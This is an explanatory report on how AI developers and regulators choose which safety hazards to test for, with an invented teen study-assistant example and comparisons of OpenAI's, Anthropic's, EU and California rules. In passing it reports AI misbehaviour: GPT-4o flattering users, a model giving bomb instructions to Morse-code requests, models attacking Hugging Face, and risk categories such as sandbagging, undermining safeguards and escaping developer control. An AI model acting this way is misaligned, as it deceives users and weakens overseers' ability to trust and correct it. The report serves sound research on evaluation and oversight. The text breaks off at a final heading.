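# Choosing Which AI Safety Claims to Test and Finding the Hazards Left Out

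## What a safety test covers, and what selecting it leaves out

A safety evaluation of an AI system is a planned test that yields evidence for or against a claim about the system's safety. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and government institutes, academics and hired specialists also run them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry association, distinguishes several methods. A benchmark has fixed tasks and fixed scoring, so users can compare models. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and look for inputs that make the system misbehave. In a controlled trial, researchers give only one of two groups access to the AI and compare how far each gets with a risky task.

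Nobody can test for every possible harm, so someone decides which ones to test for, using a criterion that they may or may not state. That criterion is the selection rule, and it matters because a good result is evidence only about the claims tested.

The practice comes partly from hazard analysis, the attempt to list what can go wrong before it does, which took shape after the Second World War in civil aviation, nuclear power, chemical plants and missile programmes. It also comes from an older approach that Leveson (2003) describes in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* as "fly-fix-fly", which meant investigating a crash and then repairing its cause. That approach works well for airliners, whose designs change slowly, but it failed for the Atlas F missile. Four of the fleet's 71 missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of entering service.

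AI benchmarks come from a tradition of comparing performance. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), early benchmarks were programs that buyers ran on several computers to decide which to buy. In the 1980s DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored common tasks for speech recognition and machine translation. Such benchmarks rank systems on a chosen task and were not designed to reveal which tasks are missing. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces how researchers came to use benchmarks to support claims that the benchmarks' designers had not considered.

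### A study assistant for teenagers

This report uses the example of a study assistant that a small company sells to schools. The product and every number given for it are invented. About 20,000 pupils aged 13 to 17 type in homework questions, and a general-purpose language model, rented from a large developer, writes the answers. A memory stores notes about each pupil between sessions, and a content filter checks each message and answer. The assistant can hand the conversation to human helpers when a pupil seems to be in trouble. The developer replaces the model with a newer version every month.

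### From loss to release decision

A loss is an outcome that the people affected or responsible regard as unacceptable, such as harm to a pupil or a leak of a pupil's private information. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss when circumstances are bad enough. Both definitions follow the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the manual for one method of hazard analysis. In its example, whether a release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant kills anyone depends partly on the wind and the distance to the closest town. The engineers can control the release but not these conditions, so the release is the hazard and the deaths are the loss. A hazard must also be something worth preventing altogether, so "aircraft closer together than the minimum separation" is a hazard but "aircraft in flight" is not, although it could lead to a crash.

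Definitions of "hazard" vary. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the wider definition from an international standard, under which a hazard is any potential source of harm, so a capability of the model itself can count as one.

One hazard is that the study assistant keeps coaching a pupil who is in danger while no human helper knows about the danger. Whether the pupil is then injured depends on their state of mind, their family and luck. The company can influence only whether the assistant notices the danger and calls someone.

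To test for this hazard, the company needs a safety claim, a statement specific enough that evidence could show it false. "The assistant is safe for teenagers" is too vague. A testable claim would be "When a pupil says plainly that they intend to hurt themselves, the assistant alerts a helper in at least 99 of 100 cases." An evaluation might consist of sending the assistant 500 scripted messages and counting the alerts. Someone with the authority to release the product then compares the count with the threshold and ships the update, delays it or changes it.

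In some industries, the claims and evidence go into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins and colleagues date its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and stress that the work behind it starts with identifying hazards. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that writing a safety case means gathering what is needed to argue that a system is safe, which is a different job from mapping every way it could fail. A persuasive case can therefore hide failure scenarios that nobody examined, which is why it matters that hazard identification comes first.

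### Four ways a hazard drops out

Sometimes nobody names the hazard. Academic cryptographers spent roughly two decades judging systems by the strength of their mathematics. The proofs were sound, but thieves did not need to break them. A 1993 survey of cash machine fraud, which Gaikwad (2026) describes in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, traced almost all of it to faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and exploited human procedures.

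A hazard can go unnamed in this way even when its broad category is on the list. Someone listing hazards would readily think of bomb-making but could easily overlook requests made in Morse code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international group of scientists, mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release.

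In other cases, someone identifies a hazard but rules it out of scope. Feakins and colleagues discuss an influential proposal for AI safety cases that covers only catastrophes, meaning "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree, can fall outside that scope even if it does a little harm to many people. A narrow scope is defensible, since a team that looks only at catastrophes may examine them properly. But the team should write down what it excluded, as Leveson and Thomas advise, or readers will assume the system is safe from hazards the team doesn't mention.

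A hazard can be known and in scope and still have no test. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that staff had discussed the risk for some time, but that no evaluation in the release process tracked it. Similarly, OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance on the chatbot that spring, but did not announce the addition of this hazard to its standard tests for new models until that October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

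The last possibility is a test whose result does not affect the decision to release. OpenAI says it had evaluations for hallucination and deception at the time, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. Some expert testers also said the new GPT-4o felt slightly off, but the company went with the favourable user ratings. It has since promised to treat such behaviour as grounds for holding back a release. This kind of gap is the hardest to see from outside because the test appears on the published list with a score beside it. To notice the gap, a reader would have to know what score blocks a release and who can block it.

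Each of these gaps needs a different remedy. If nobody has named a hazard, finding it takes other people or other search methods. If a hazard was excluded, the remedy is to argue with whoever set the scope. If a test is missing, someone has to build it. If a test has no effect, more testing wastes money until someone attaches a consequence to the result.

### Capability, propensity, safeguard and deployment claims

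Safety claims also differ in what they are about, and evidence for one kind does little for another.

A capability claim is about what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it, for example that the model behind the study assistant cannot produce a working recipe for a nerve agent even with the filter off and a chemist writing the prompts. A propensity claim is about what the model tends to do, for example that when a pupil insists on a wrong answer, it corrects the pupil at least 95 times in 100. A safeguard claim is about the protections around the model, for example that the filter stops 99 of 100 requests for methods of self-harm, including misspelt ones. A deployment claim is about the whole product among real users, for example that a pupil whom the assistant hands off at nine in the evening hears from a human helper within ten minutes.

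Testing only what an AI system can do doesn't show how likely it is to cause harm, because that also depends on what the system is inclined to do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for tests of both capabilities and propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) provides some experimental support for treating them separately. It introduced tests for four propensities, including risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions beyond one's knowledge, and found that systems with similar capabilities performed differently, in predictable ways, when their propensities differed. Because these traits are mild, the result supports the distinction between capability and propensity better than it supports any particular way of measuring a tendency to deceive.

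It is also much harder to show that a model cannot do something than to show that it can. When a model fails at a dangerous task, the tester may not have found the right prompt or tool. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that established methods cannot give high-confidence assurance about a model's worst-case risks. Touzet and colleagues argue that even a reliable capability score is only one input to a risk estimate, because harm also depends on who uses the model, against what target and by what route.

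Safeguard test results go out of date. The Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating these tests after further training, when the protections change, when the model gains a tool, and when someone builds it into a larger system. The study assistant therefore needs retesting at least once a month. Some claims about deployment can't be tested until the system is deployed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that certain faults, such as an AI agent's reliance on outdated information, may show up only in real use.

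### Ten passes out of ten

Suppose the company runs ten tests on the June version of the study assistant, and it passes them all. Seven check that it refuses to supply sexual content, methods of self-harm, advice on drugs, advice on weapons, hate speech, taunts about a classmate, and another pupil's data. The other three check its resistance to known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), its accuracy in maths and science, and whether it alerts a helper when a pupil says outright that they are in danger.

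Each of these tests starts a new session with an empty memory, which keeps the runs comparable but can miss hazards that develop across sessions. For example, a pupil might mention one evening that skipping lunch leaves more time for revision. A week later, the pupil asks how many calories a body burns at rest, saying it's for biology homework. The week after that, the pupil asks for a strict daily timetable without breaks. The memory has kept only a note that the pupil responds well to firm encouragement, so the assistant encourages the pupil firmly. No single message triggers the filter, so no helper is told.

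More prompts of the same kind would not have exposed this failure, because it can occur only when the memory contains something. If a single run exposes a failure with probability *p*, then *n* independent runs expose it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 95% for *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 300. With an empty memory, *p* is zero, so the probability is zero for every *n*.

The memory problem is an unexamined hazard, one for which no test, analysis or monitoring produces evidence, whether or not anyone has named it. The pass rate doesn't reflect such hazards. Coverage, the share of a stated list of hazards for which the tests give usable evidence, reflects only the ones on the list. If the company has listed 16 hazards and its ten tests give usable evidence about eight, the pass rate is 100% and the coverage is 50%. If the memory problem is a seventeenth hazard that nobody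 wrote down, coverage is still 50%. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) warns that a developer can report extensive testing for bias and hallucination and still leave entire categories of risk unexamined.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a hazard of this type in a real product, where risks emerge across separate conversations and the later one can look harmless by itself. OpenAI had a model write short notes that carry safety-relevant facts into later conversations. In tests spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so it is unclear how often the model failed before the change.

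### Choosing a test and measuring well

A company can choose the right hazard to test and still measure it badly, for example if the automatic grader in the study assistant's self-harm test misreads teenage slang. Whether a test measures what it claims to measure is usually called construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 benchmarks, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports from that review that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Poor selection and poor measurement overlap when the tasks in a test cover too little of its subject. Such a benchmark can return the same score every time and still miss part of what it is about. The two problems are still worth separating, as Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) do in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks.

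Testing a model only in English can miss unsafe answers that it gives in other languages. In a small experiment, Gaikwad gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024, 75 harmful requests from a standard English benchmark, along with machine translations of them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but it gave 35 in 375 (9.3%) across the other five languages.

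The same data do have measurement problems. Gaikwad began with 100 requests and discarded 25 about copyright, because the model could recite English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones, so its apparent good behaviour in Yoruba was only incompetence. The English failure rate of zero is also uncertain. The larger of the two remaining groups had 50 requests, and finding no failures in 50 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. The 9.3% figure comes from labels assigned by a small automatic classifier and not checked by a native speaker. It also uses the same 75 requests five times, which is less informative than using 375 separate requests. Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof, which seems right. Adding languages revealed failures that the English list had missed, but how common they are remains poorly measured.

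## Finding the rule behind a developer's test list

A reader needs two documents to work out why a developer tested for some hazards and not others. One is the safety framework, a company policy that sets out which risks the company will test for and how it will respond to a bad result. The other is the system card, a report on a model's tests and their results, published with the model. The framework contains the selection rule, as far as the company states it, and the system card shows how the company applied that rule to one model.

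Few frameworks have a heading called "selection rule", so the reader has to piece the rule together from the definition of harm, the list of risk categories, the conditions for adding a category, the description of which models the policy covers, and the passage on who signs off. The definition of harm is easy to miss. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts it in a footnote on the first page, though it affects what OpenAI tests more than most of the main text does.

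The table compares that framework with version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. OpenAI sorts risks into Tracked Categories, which it tests for before each release its framework covers, and Research Categories, for which it is still developing tests. Anthropic lists capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger protection.

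| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds, for known and for novel weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No threshold of its own |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Threshold |
| AI that acts against the people in charge of it | Several Research Categories | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | No threshold of its own |
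| Persuasion | Outside the framework since 2025 | No threshold of its own |

Both documents change, so the date of the version matters. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. OpenAI's criteria date from April 2025. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it needed a broader approach and would revise the framework. It was still rating models by the framework when it announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its model Astra had reached the highest level for cybersecurity.

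### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable".

"Plausible" means that someone can describe a causal path from the capability to severe harm. This requirement excludes vague fears, but also any hazard whose mechanism nobody has worked out yet. OpenAI gives this kind of reason for not tracking autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and acquires the resources to keep running. It considers the threat models too immature, meaning the step-by-step accounts of how the harm would happen.

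"Measurable" means that OpenAI can build or borrow capability tests that closely track the potential for harm. Nuclear weapons became a Research Category in 2025 largely because governments keep the necessary expertise secret, so OpenAI can't fully study the risk without access to classified information. The criterion can also perpetuate itself, because a harm that nobody can measure stays untracked, and a company has less reason to develop ways to measure harms it doesn't track. The Research Categories partly make up for this, since OpenAI promises to work on threat models and tests for them. But the criterion requires tests of *capability*, which suit bomb-making much better than flattery, because any fluent model can flatter and a useful test would measure how often it does.

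Harm counts as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. One pupil's suicide is far below that threshold, and so is a leak of every record a school holds. Harm spread thinly over many people is harder to classify. Suppose a chatbot with 500 million users contributes to a grave injury in one of every 100,000 users each year. That is 5,000 people a year, enough to count as severe, because the definition doesn't require the injuries to come from a single event.

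A risk is "net new" if nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI. This excludes harms that people have long caused without AI, such as fraud and propaganda. However, whether a risk counts as net new depends on how it is described, because the comparison includes the outcome's scale, its cost and who is behind it. For example, fraud by one person who holds a million personalised conversations a day may count. The fixed date is a strength because if OpenAI compared each model only with the one before it, a series of small increases in risk could pass without any of them looking new.

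The fifth criterion, which does the most to exclude slow harms, requires that the damage be felt immediately or be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. The imaginary chatbot injures its 5,000 people one at a time, and its developer could repair it, so the risk fails this criterion even though it passed on severity. Emotional dependence on a chatbot would probably fail too, as would the loss of writing skills among pupils who stop writing their own essays. A slow harm can still qualify if nobody could undo it, and OpenAI calls the risk from AI self-improvement "potentially irremediable". The criterion's weakness is that a harm with a feasible remedy may never get one, because someone has to notice the harm first and people are less likely to notice a harm that is off the list.

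The study assistant's memory problem, in which notes from earlier sessions lead it to encourage a pupil's disordered eating, meets some of the criteria but not others. The causal path is plausible, and a test with several linked sessions could measure it. But the harm from this product falls far short of thousands of injuries, develops over weeks, and could be repaired. OpenAI's framework, which was never meant to cover such hazards, would therefore not track it. The company that rents the model can learn almost nothing about this hazard from good results under the developer's framework, so it has to run the test itself.

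### Which models the framework covers

A framework also specifies which *models* to test. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, agents that substantially advance the frontier, and existing models whose conditions of use change significantly. An incremental update is covered only if it brings "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". If OpenAI has found that a model does not reach its thresholds, fine-tuned or compressed versions of that model ordinarily need no further safety measures.

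This rule is reasonable for weapons risks, since a small update seldom adds much to a model's knowledge of virology. It works less well for hazards that depend on a model's habits, because an update can change those without changing its capabilities, as happened when an update made GPT-4o flatter users. The study assistant's supplier replaces the model every month, and a rule like this one would allow most of those replacements without new tests.

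### The case for a short list

OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that other parts of its safety work deal with lesser harms. Anthropic also wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and handles other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

There is also a practical argument for limiting the list. Each tracked risk needs a threat model, thresholds, automated tests for every covered model and sometimes slow, expensive studies such as laboratory trials. If a model reaches the level OpenAI calls High, the company cannot release it until safeguards are in place. At the next level, Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development. A company is unlikely to accept these restrictions because of a test it doesn't trust, and few harms have tests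 it can trust that much.

OpenAI's handling of Astra is some evidence that listing a hazard affects what a developer does. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that the model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, it then required its strictest security for all work on Astra and monitoring whenever the model used tools. Many training and evaluation jobs stayed paused until they met the new standard. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, so the listing was not the only cause of these measures. The 2025 framework also called for halting development at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, but some training of Astra continued under the new controls. Whether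 OpenAI followed that rule depends on whether those controls count as the standard that the framework had left undefined. OpenAI released the model in September.

So a short list can be good if the harms it leaves out go to another process that can also stop a release. If they go to a team that writes policy, or to a dashboard that nobody has to act on, the developer neglects them by focusing on catastrophe. Persuasion is a useful test case because OpenAI moved it off its list to be handled elsewhere.

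### What happened to persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework included persuasion as a category, but the company removed it in April 2025. OpenAI now says that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but doesn't specify which criteria they fail. The most likely are severity and speed. A campaign that shifts opinion before an election may do great damage, but it works gradually and its damage is hard to measure in deaths or dollars. OpenAI also argued that many of these risks need society-wide solutions.

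*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the replacement, which had three parts. The Model Spec, OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave, would cover the subject. Usage rules would restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and investigators would look for misuse, including covert influence operations. These measures may well reduce harm, but none is a test with a threshold that a new model must pass before release.

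The category returned in 2026 in a different document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It sets out three tiers of risk, with examples, for each of the other three categories but none for manipulation. It notes only that the approach "remains exploratory" and that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing before it.

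OpenAI has a point about monitoring, because whether a propaganda campaign works depends on its audience, its timing and the accounts that spread it, and a test of the model alone captures none of these. But monitoring finds a campaign only once it has begun, and it is better at spotting a coordinated operation than a model persuading one lonely person in private. Monitoring therefore gives OpenAI some evidence about persuasion, but OpenAI has no published threshold at which this hazard would hold up a release.

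Google DeepMind made the opposite decision in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. The two developers had much the same evidence and made their decisions within six months of each other, which suggests that the science did not settle the matter.

### Anthropic's rule, and who decides

Anthropic's policy has no equivalent of the five criteria. It covers "catastrophic risk", which it describes as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. It uses the term in its plain meaning and sets no threshold in deaths or dollars. Anthropic also publishes a separate Risk Report every three to six months, which must state the criteria the company used to decide what to assess.

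The policy still shows some selection. One threshold concerns AI that could automate research in fields where rapid progress might upset the balance of power, and it names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only AI research, for several reasons, including that models are probably strongest there and that the field is "more tractable to assess" than the others. Choosing a field because it is easier to assess applies OpenAI's "measurable" criterion within a single category. Because the table above shows only one threshold for all four fields, a reader could easily assume that Anthropic's tests cover them all.

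The two companies also differ over AI that deceives or sabotages. Anthropic sets a threshold for it, which applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge. OpenAI splits it among Research Categories such as "Undermining Safeguards" and "Sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test). Under OpenAI's framework, evidence that a model undermines its safeguards leads to stricter requirements only if the model has also reached High in a tracked category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, notes that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. A deceptive model that was poor at hacking would therefore get less scrutiny.

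Insiders make the decisions at both companies. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, reviews the test results and settles unclear cases about which models the policy covers. But the group only makes recommendations; OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. The company brings in outside testers when it judges that a release warrants them.

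The staff who carry out this process may have changed, which matters to readers of the framework because how well the process works depends on them. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models posing the risk anyway. The board must also approve changes to the policy. Anthropic commits to having a third party check about once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures,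 but not whether its judgements were sound. Outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the trust requests it, or if the report both covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI welcomed the reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rest largely on what the company says about itself.

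### What developers publish about other harms

The frameworks state what the companies intend to test for catastrophic risks. For less severe harms, the best evidence about practice is *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The study covers seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

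The researchers collected 186 reports that developers had published with their models, and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by third parties. They scored how much detail each gave on each of seven subjects. A score of 0 meant no mention, 1 a vague mention ("we check for bias"), 2 a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the result. Developers' own reporting averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Third-party evaluations scored higher on all seven subjects.

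The two averages are not quite comparable. The team found third-party papers by searching for each subject, so a paper on bias was in the sample because it covered bias. It chose developers' reports by model, so those could score zero on every subject. The third-party average could hardly be as high as 2.64 if the bias papers had also received zeros for carbon emissions. The comparison shows that outsiders who study one of these harms describe their work far better than developers do, but it doesn't show that outsiders cover the harms evenly. They mostly examine popular American and Chinese models, and almost none report on labour.

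The 0.77 figure may also be too high for release reports. Weighting the study's quarterly averages by the number of models gives about 0.56 for the 186 reports. The higher figure probably includes results that developers published later.

Among selected developers, the company averages were 1.30 for Google, 1.18 for Meta, 0.74 for OpenAI, 0.51 for Anthropic and 0.32 for Mistral. Labour conditions were the least-mentioned subject, appearing in only 15 of the 186 developers' reports (8.06%). Outsiders can't fill that gap, because only the developer knows whom it hired, where and on what terms. Much of the information about energy use is also known only to the developer.

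Reporting got worse over time, though not steadily. The average score for release reports fell from 0.46 in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.28 in the second, then rose to 0.66 in the third, the last that the study covers. The rise is weak evidence of a recovery, because the third-quarter average covers only 11 models and a different mix of companies releases models each quarter. Over the same two quarters, scores for bias and sensitive content more than doubled, but the score for environmental impact fell from 0.27 to 0.18, compared with 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022. Comparisons within one company are better evidence. Meta reported in detail on bias for its early models, up to Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent one.

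Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers in September 2025 about why organisations run or drop such tests. One said evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said the company was playing down bias because of the political climate. Another said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies reported nothing rather than look bad. By these accounts, developers favour tests for sensitive content because a toxic answer embarrasses the company and because such content is comparatively easy to define and measure. Others mentioned a shortage of staff and the time needed to design a sound test where none exists.

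These motives are also selection rules, and no framework contains them. Ten volunteers, mostly from Europe and North America, can't establish how common such motives are, and they were discussing social harms, not weapons. Still, their accounts fit the pattern in the scores, which can be used to check a developer's claim that it lacks a good method. The claim may be true if the company has never reported on the subject, as it often is for privacy. But if the company used to report on it and stopped, as several did with energy use, a method evidently existed and something else changed.

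The study scored only what developers published, so a test that a company ran but kept private looks the same as one that nobody ran. For readers outside the company, though, the two have much the same effect, since neither gives them evidence to weigh. The study also scored detail rather than quality, so a thoroughly described bad test could earn a 3.

### Questions to put to a system card

OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations for each tracked category and its reasons for deciding to release. Its framework includes no such promise about harms outside the tracked categories. A card can therefore meet every requirement of the policy and still omit a hazard that a reader cares about. These questions help a reader check for such omissions.

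1. Which version of which framework does the card follow, and how does that version define serious harm? If the hazard in question could never meet the definition, its absence from the card means nothing either way.

2. What did the previous card include that this one leaves out? For anything missing, look for where the company moved it and whether a bad result there can delay a release.

3. Did the company test this model, or does the card rely on results from an earlier one? The tested version should also match the one on sale in its memory, tools and filters. For dangerous capabilities, a version without refusals is the better choice, since it shows what an attacker might extract.

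4. What result would have stopped the release, and did anyone write it down beforehand? OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests, but the final finding is a matter of overall judgement. A card should say when the judgement and the number disagreed.

5. Who could overrule the people who ran the tests, and did they?

6. Who chose the questions that outside testers worked on? An independent laboratory that answers a question set by the developer checks the developer's measurements but leaves the developer's selection as it was.

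7. Have the tests changed since the last card, or since this one first appeared? OpenAI (2026) revised its card for GPT-6 Astra after the release to note that it had updated some alignment evaluations, and added the model's results on the new versions. Without such a note, a reader may mistake an easier test for a safer model.

8. What does the card withhold? Anthropic undertakes to disclose each redaction in its Risk Reports and to try to give a brief reason. Where a card has no such notice, the reader can't tell a hazard that the company tested in private from one that it never tested.

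## What laws, government institutes and outside evaluators add to the list

Developers write their own frameworks, but others can add to the list of tests. The European Union lists four risks in a code that developers sign, California law defines catastrophic risk, and government institutes and independent researchers run their own tests. Each also has its own rule for choosing which hazards to cover, and a hazard like the study assistant's memory problem can fall outside all of these rules.

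### The EU's four fixed risks and the duty to look for others

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks specific to those models' capabilities. The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and Meta refused.

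The drafters expected the rules on systemic risk to bind only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the drafters warned that hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few years.

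Every signatory must assess four risks, regardless of its own view of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. The requirement to assess manipulation probably explains why OpenAI put it back in its documents in 2026, since California's law doesn't mention it.

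Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The procedure runs as follows.

1. The developer compiles a list of risks that the model might pose, under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) mentions major accidents and harm to democratic processes among the examples. Public mental health, privacy and discrimination are also there. The developer has to consult the research literature, its experience with this model and similar ones (including near misses), and anything relevant from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

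2. It analyses each risk on the list. Some of the questions are about the nature of the risk, such as how fast the harm would spread and whether anyone could reverse it. Others are about its source, which might be the model's capabilities, its propensities, or the tools and access that people give it.

3. It decides which of these risks are systemic. The risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact in the EU, and be able to spread at scale.

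4. It adds the four fixed risks, if they are not there already.

5. It writes scenarios for each risk that remains, describing how the harm could come about.

The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists five kinds of analysis that a signatory must do for each risk identified through this procedure, including running evaluations on the model. OpenAI's framework allows a risk to stay in a Research Category until there is a good test for it, but the Code has no equivalent category. That is a strength, though it also gives a developer a reason to drop a risk at the third step, because each extra risk means extra testing. The developer must send the AI Office a report before the model goes on sale, so the office can check the reasoning, but the public sees a summary at most.

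The study assistant's memory problem shows how a hazard can be excluded at that third step. The Code places no duties on the small company that sells the assistant, because it binds the developer of the underlying model. That developer should consider the software that others will foreseeably build with its model, which could include a memory. It also has to consider a list of examples that includes public mental health. But a much older chatbot could also have encouraged a pupil to keep to a punishing timetable, so the developer can argue that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models and set it aside. This argument resembles OpenAI's "net new" criterion, which compares today's risks with those of 2021.

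METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, wrote a sample framework based on the Code's third draft. The sample lists the four fixed risks as known dangers and has a separate process for discovering others. A reader can look for the same two parts in a real developer's framework. If the discovery process has never added a fifth risk, the reader can't tell from the framework alone whether the developer found nothing or didn't look very hard.

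### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law centers on "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

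The incident must also happen in one of three ways the law names. The model may give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It may evade the control of its developer or user. Or it may, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

Lawmakers narrowed the definition as the bill progressed. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists new exemptions for lawful activity by the federal government, losses in share value, and information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. Lawmakers also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, so near misses in those categories need not be reported to the state.

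The threshold of 50 people in California's SB 53 is far lower than the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But SB 53 covers only harm from a "single incident", which excludes harm that reaches people one by one. The hypothetical chatbot that gravely injures 5,000 users a year is severe enough for OpenAI's definition and fails only on other criteria, but it doesn't count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

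| Hazard | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a biological weapon | Must assess | Covered |
| A model escapes its developer's control and causes mass casualties | Must assess | Covered |
| A human hacker uses a model as a tool against a power grid | Must assess | Not covered if the human stays in charge |
| A campaign uses a model to manipulate voters | Must assess | Not covered |
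| A chatbot harms many users' mental health, one at a time | Must consider, may set aside | Not covered |

SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, but it doesn't specify which tests to run. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to the summary on BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. According to the bill's digest on CalMatters, a California news site, developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models in-house. These summaries are useful because system cards mostly describe models that are being released to the public.

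*California SB 53* (2025) has no equivalent of the EU's duty to search for further risks. It also concentrates on the largest developers, though the California Legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need another law. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

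### Whether EU law reaches a model in testing

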